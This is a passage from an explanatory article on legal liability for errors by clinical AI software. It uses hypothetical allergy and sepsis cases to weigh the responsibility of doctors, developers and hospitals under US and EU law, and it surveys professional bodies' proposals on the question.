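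| Doctor | Would a careful doctor have checked for allergies? | Would a careful doctor have ruled out sepsis before rejecting the order? |

In the first version, the doctor can't simply blame the software, because checking allergies was part of prescribing long before AI. The doctor's defence is stronger if the screen showed "no known allergies" and the doctor had no sign of a fault. The developer may argue that it sold the software for use by a doctor who would check the order. That argument is weaker if the developer knew from tests that doctors miss many such errors.

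In the second version, rejecting the order isn't negligent in itself, because only about one in six of the invented system's alerts is correct. But the log records that the doctor was warned, and the patient's vital signs alone gave a NEWS2 score of seven. A note that the doctor examined her, found bleeding and planned to reassess her in 20 minutes would help the defence much more than a rejection with no reason given.

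Her family must also prove that the delay caused her death. Suppose 30% of similar patients die after such a delay and 22% die with prompt treatment. Of every 30 deaths after a delay, prompt treatment would have prevented eight, or 27%. The family would lose under the usual "more likely than not" test, even if the doctor was careless. Some states allow a claim for the lost chance of survival, which usually pays only part of the damages.

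Courts can divide responsibility. If damages in the first version are $1 million, a court might assign 50% to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the doctor. If the hospital agreed in its purchase contract to cover the developer's losses, it could owe $800,000, plus the doctor's $200,000 if it employs the doctor.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims against makers of devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Exempt software doesn't go through that review, so its developer can't use this defence.

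The EU is making it easier to bring claims against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts must presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive doesn't cover the doctor's negligence, which remains a matter for national law.

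### Whether "clinician in the loop" shifts the blame

In *The BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that relying on clinicians to review AI outputs moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend such review, they write, but it assumes that people already short of time can care for patients and also reliably catch errors in complex systems whose workings they can't see. They argue that developers can then release products faster while doctors become the final guarantors of the products' safety.

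A doctor who overrides an AI tool's advice on a thyroid nodule may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the tool was right. Fear of liability could therefore push doctors to accept advice they think is wrong, which would defeat the purpose of having them review it.

The opposing argument is that clinical authority brings responsibility. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test and refuse the software's advice, and the developer can do none of these things for a particular patient. If doctors want the final decision, they should answer for how they make it. Patients also benefit from having an identifiable person who owes them a duty of care, instead of a hospital and a software company that blame each other.

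This argument justifies holding doctors responsible for careless decisions, but not for every error they fail to catch. Doctors, developers and hospitals should each be responsible for the harm they could reasonably have prevented. In the allergy case, the doctor could have asked the patient about allergies, but only the developer could have changed how the software handled an empty list, and only the hospital could have given the doctor more time.

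Greater liability may not make physicians better reviewers. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy, though none faced a real lawsuit.

### What professional bodies want

In late 2026, several American organisations proposed new rules. None of these proposals is law.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This argument is strong for faults in the model, which a doctor usually can't detect from one case, but weaker for faults in how a hospital uses the model, such as a badly chosen threshold or too few reviewers.

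The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that also supports responsible innovation. In October it published a framework for AI agents, under which AI may be given clinical authority only when evidence supports it, according to Bruce's *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (2026). The framework also sets out four questions to guide liability and licensure. It doesn't bind developers or courts, but a lawyer might cite it as evidence of good practice.

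The Federation of State Medical Boards wants tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, points out that the recommendations could have major implications if state boards adopt them. The federation can't impose them. State boards mainly license and discipline doctors, so some states might need new legislation before a board could supervise a software company. A state can also loosen its rules, as Utah did when it waived some of its laws for Doctronic.

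In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports judging risk by both autonomy and consequences, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, and they offered competing advice.

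Hospitals can settle some of these questions by contract. A purchase agreement can require the developer to disclose known failures, report new ones promptly and pay for harm caused by defects in the software. The hospital can also promise not to discipline doctors for rejecting an output in good faith if they record the reason.
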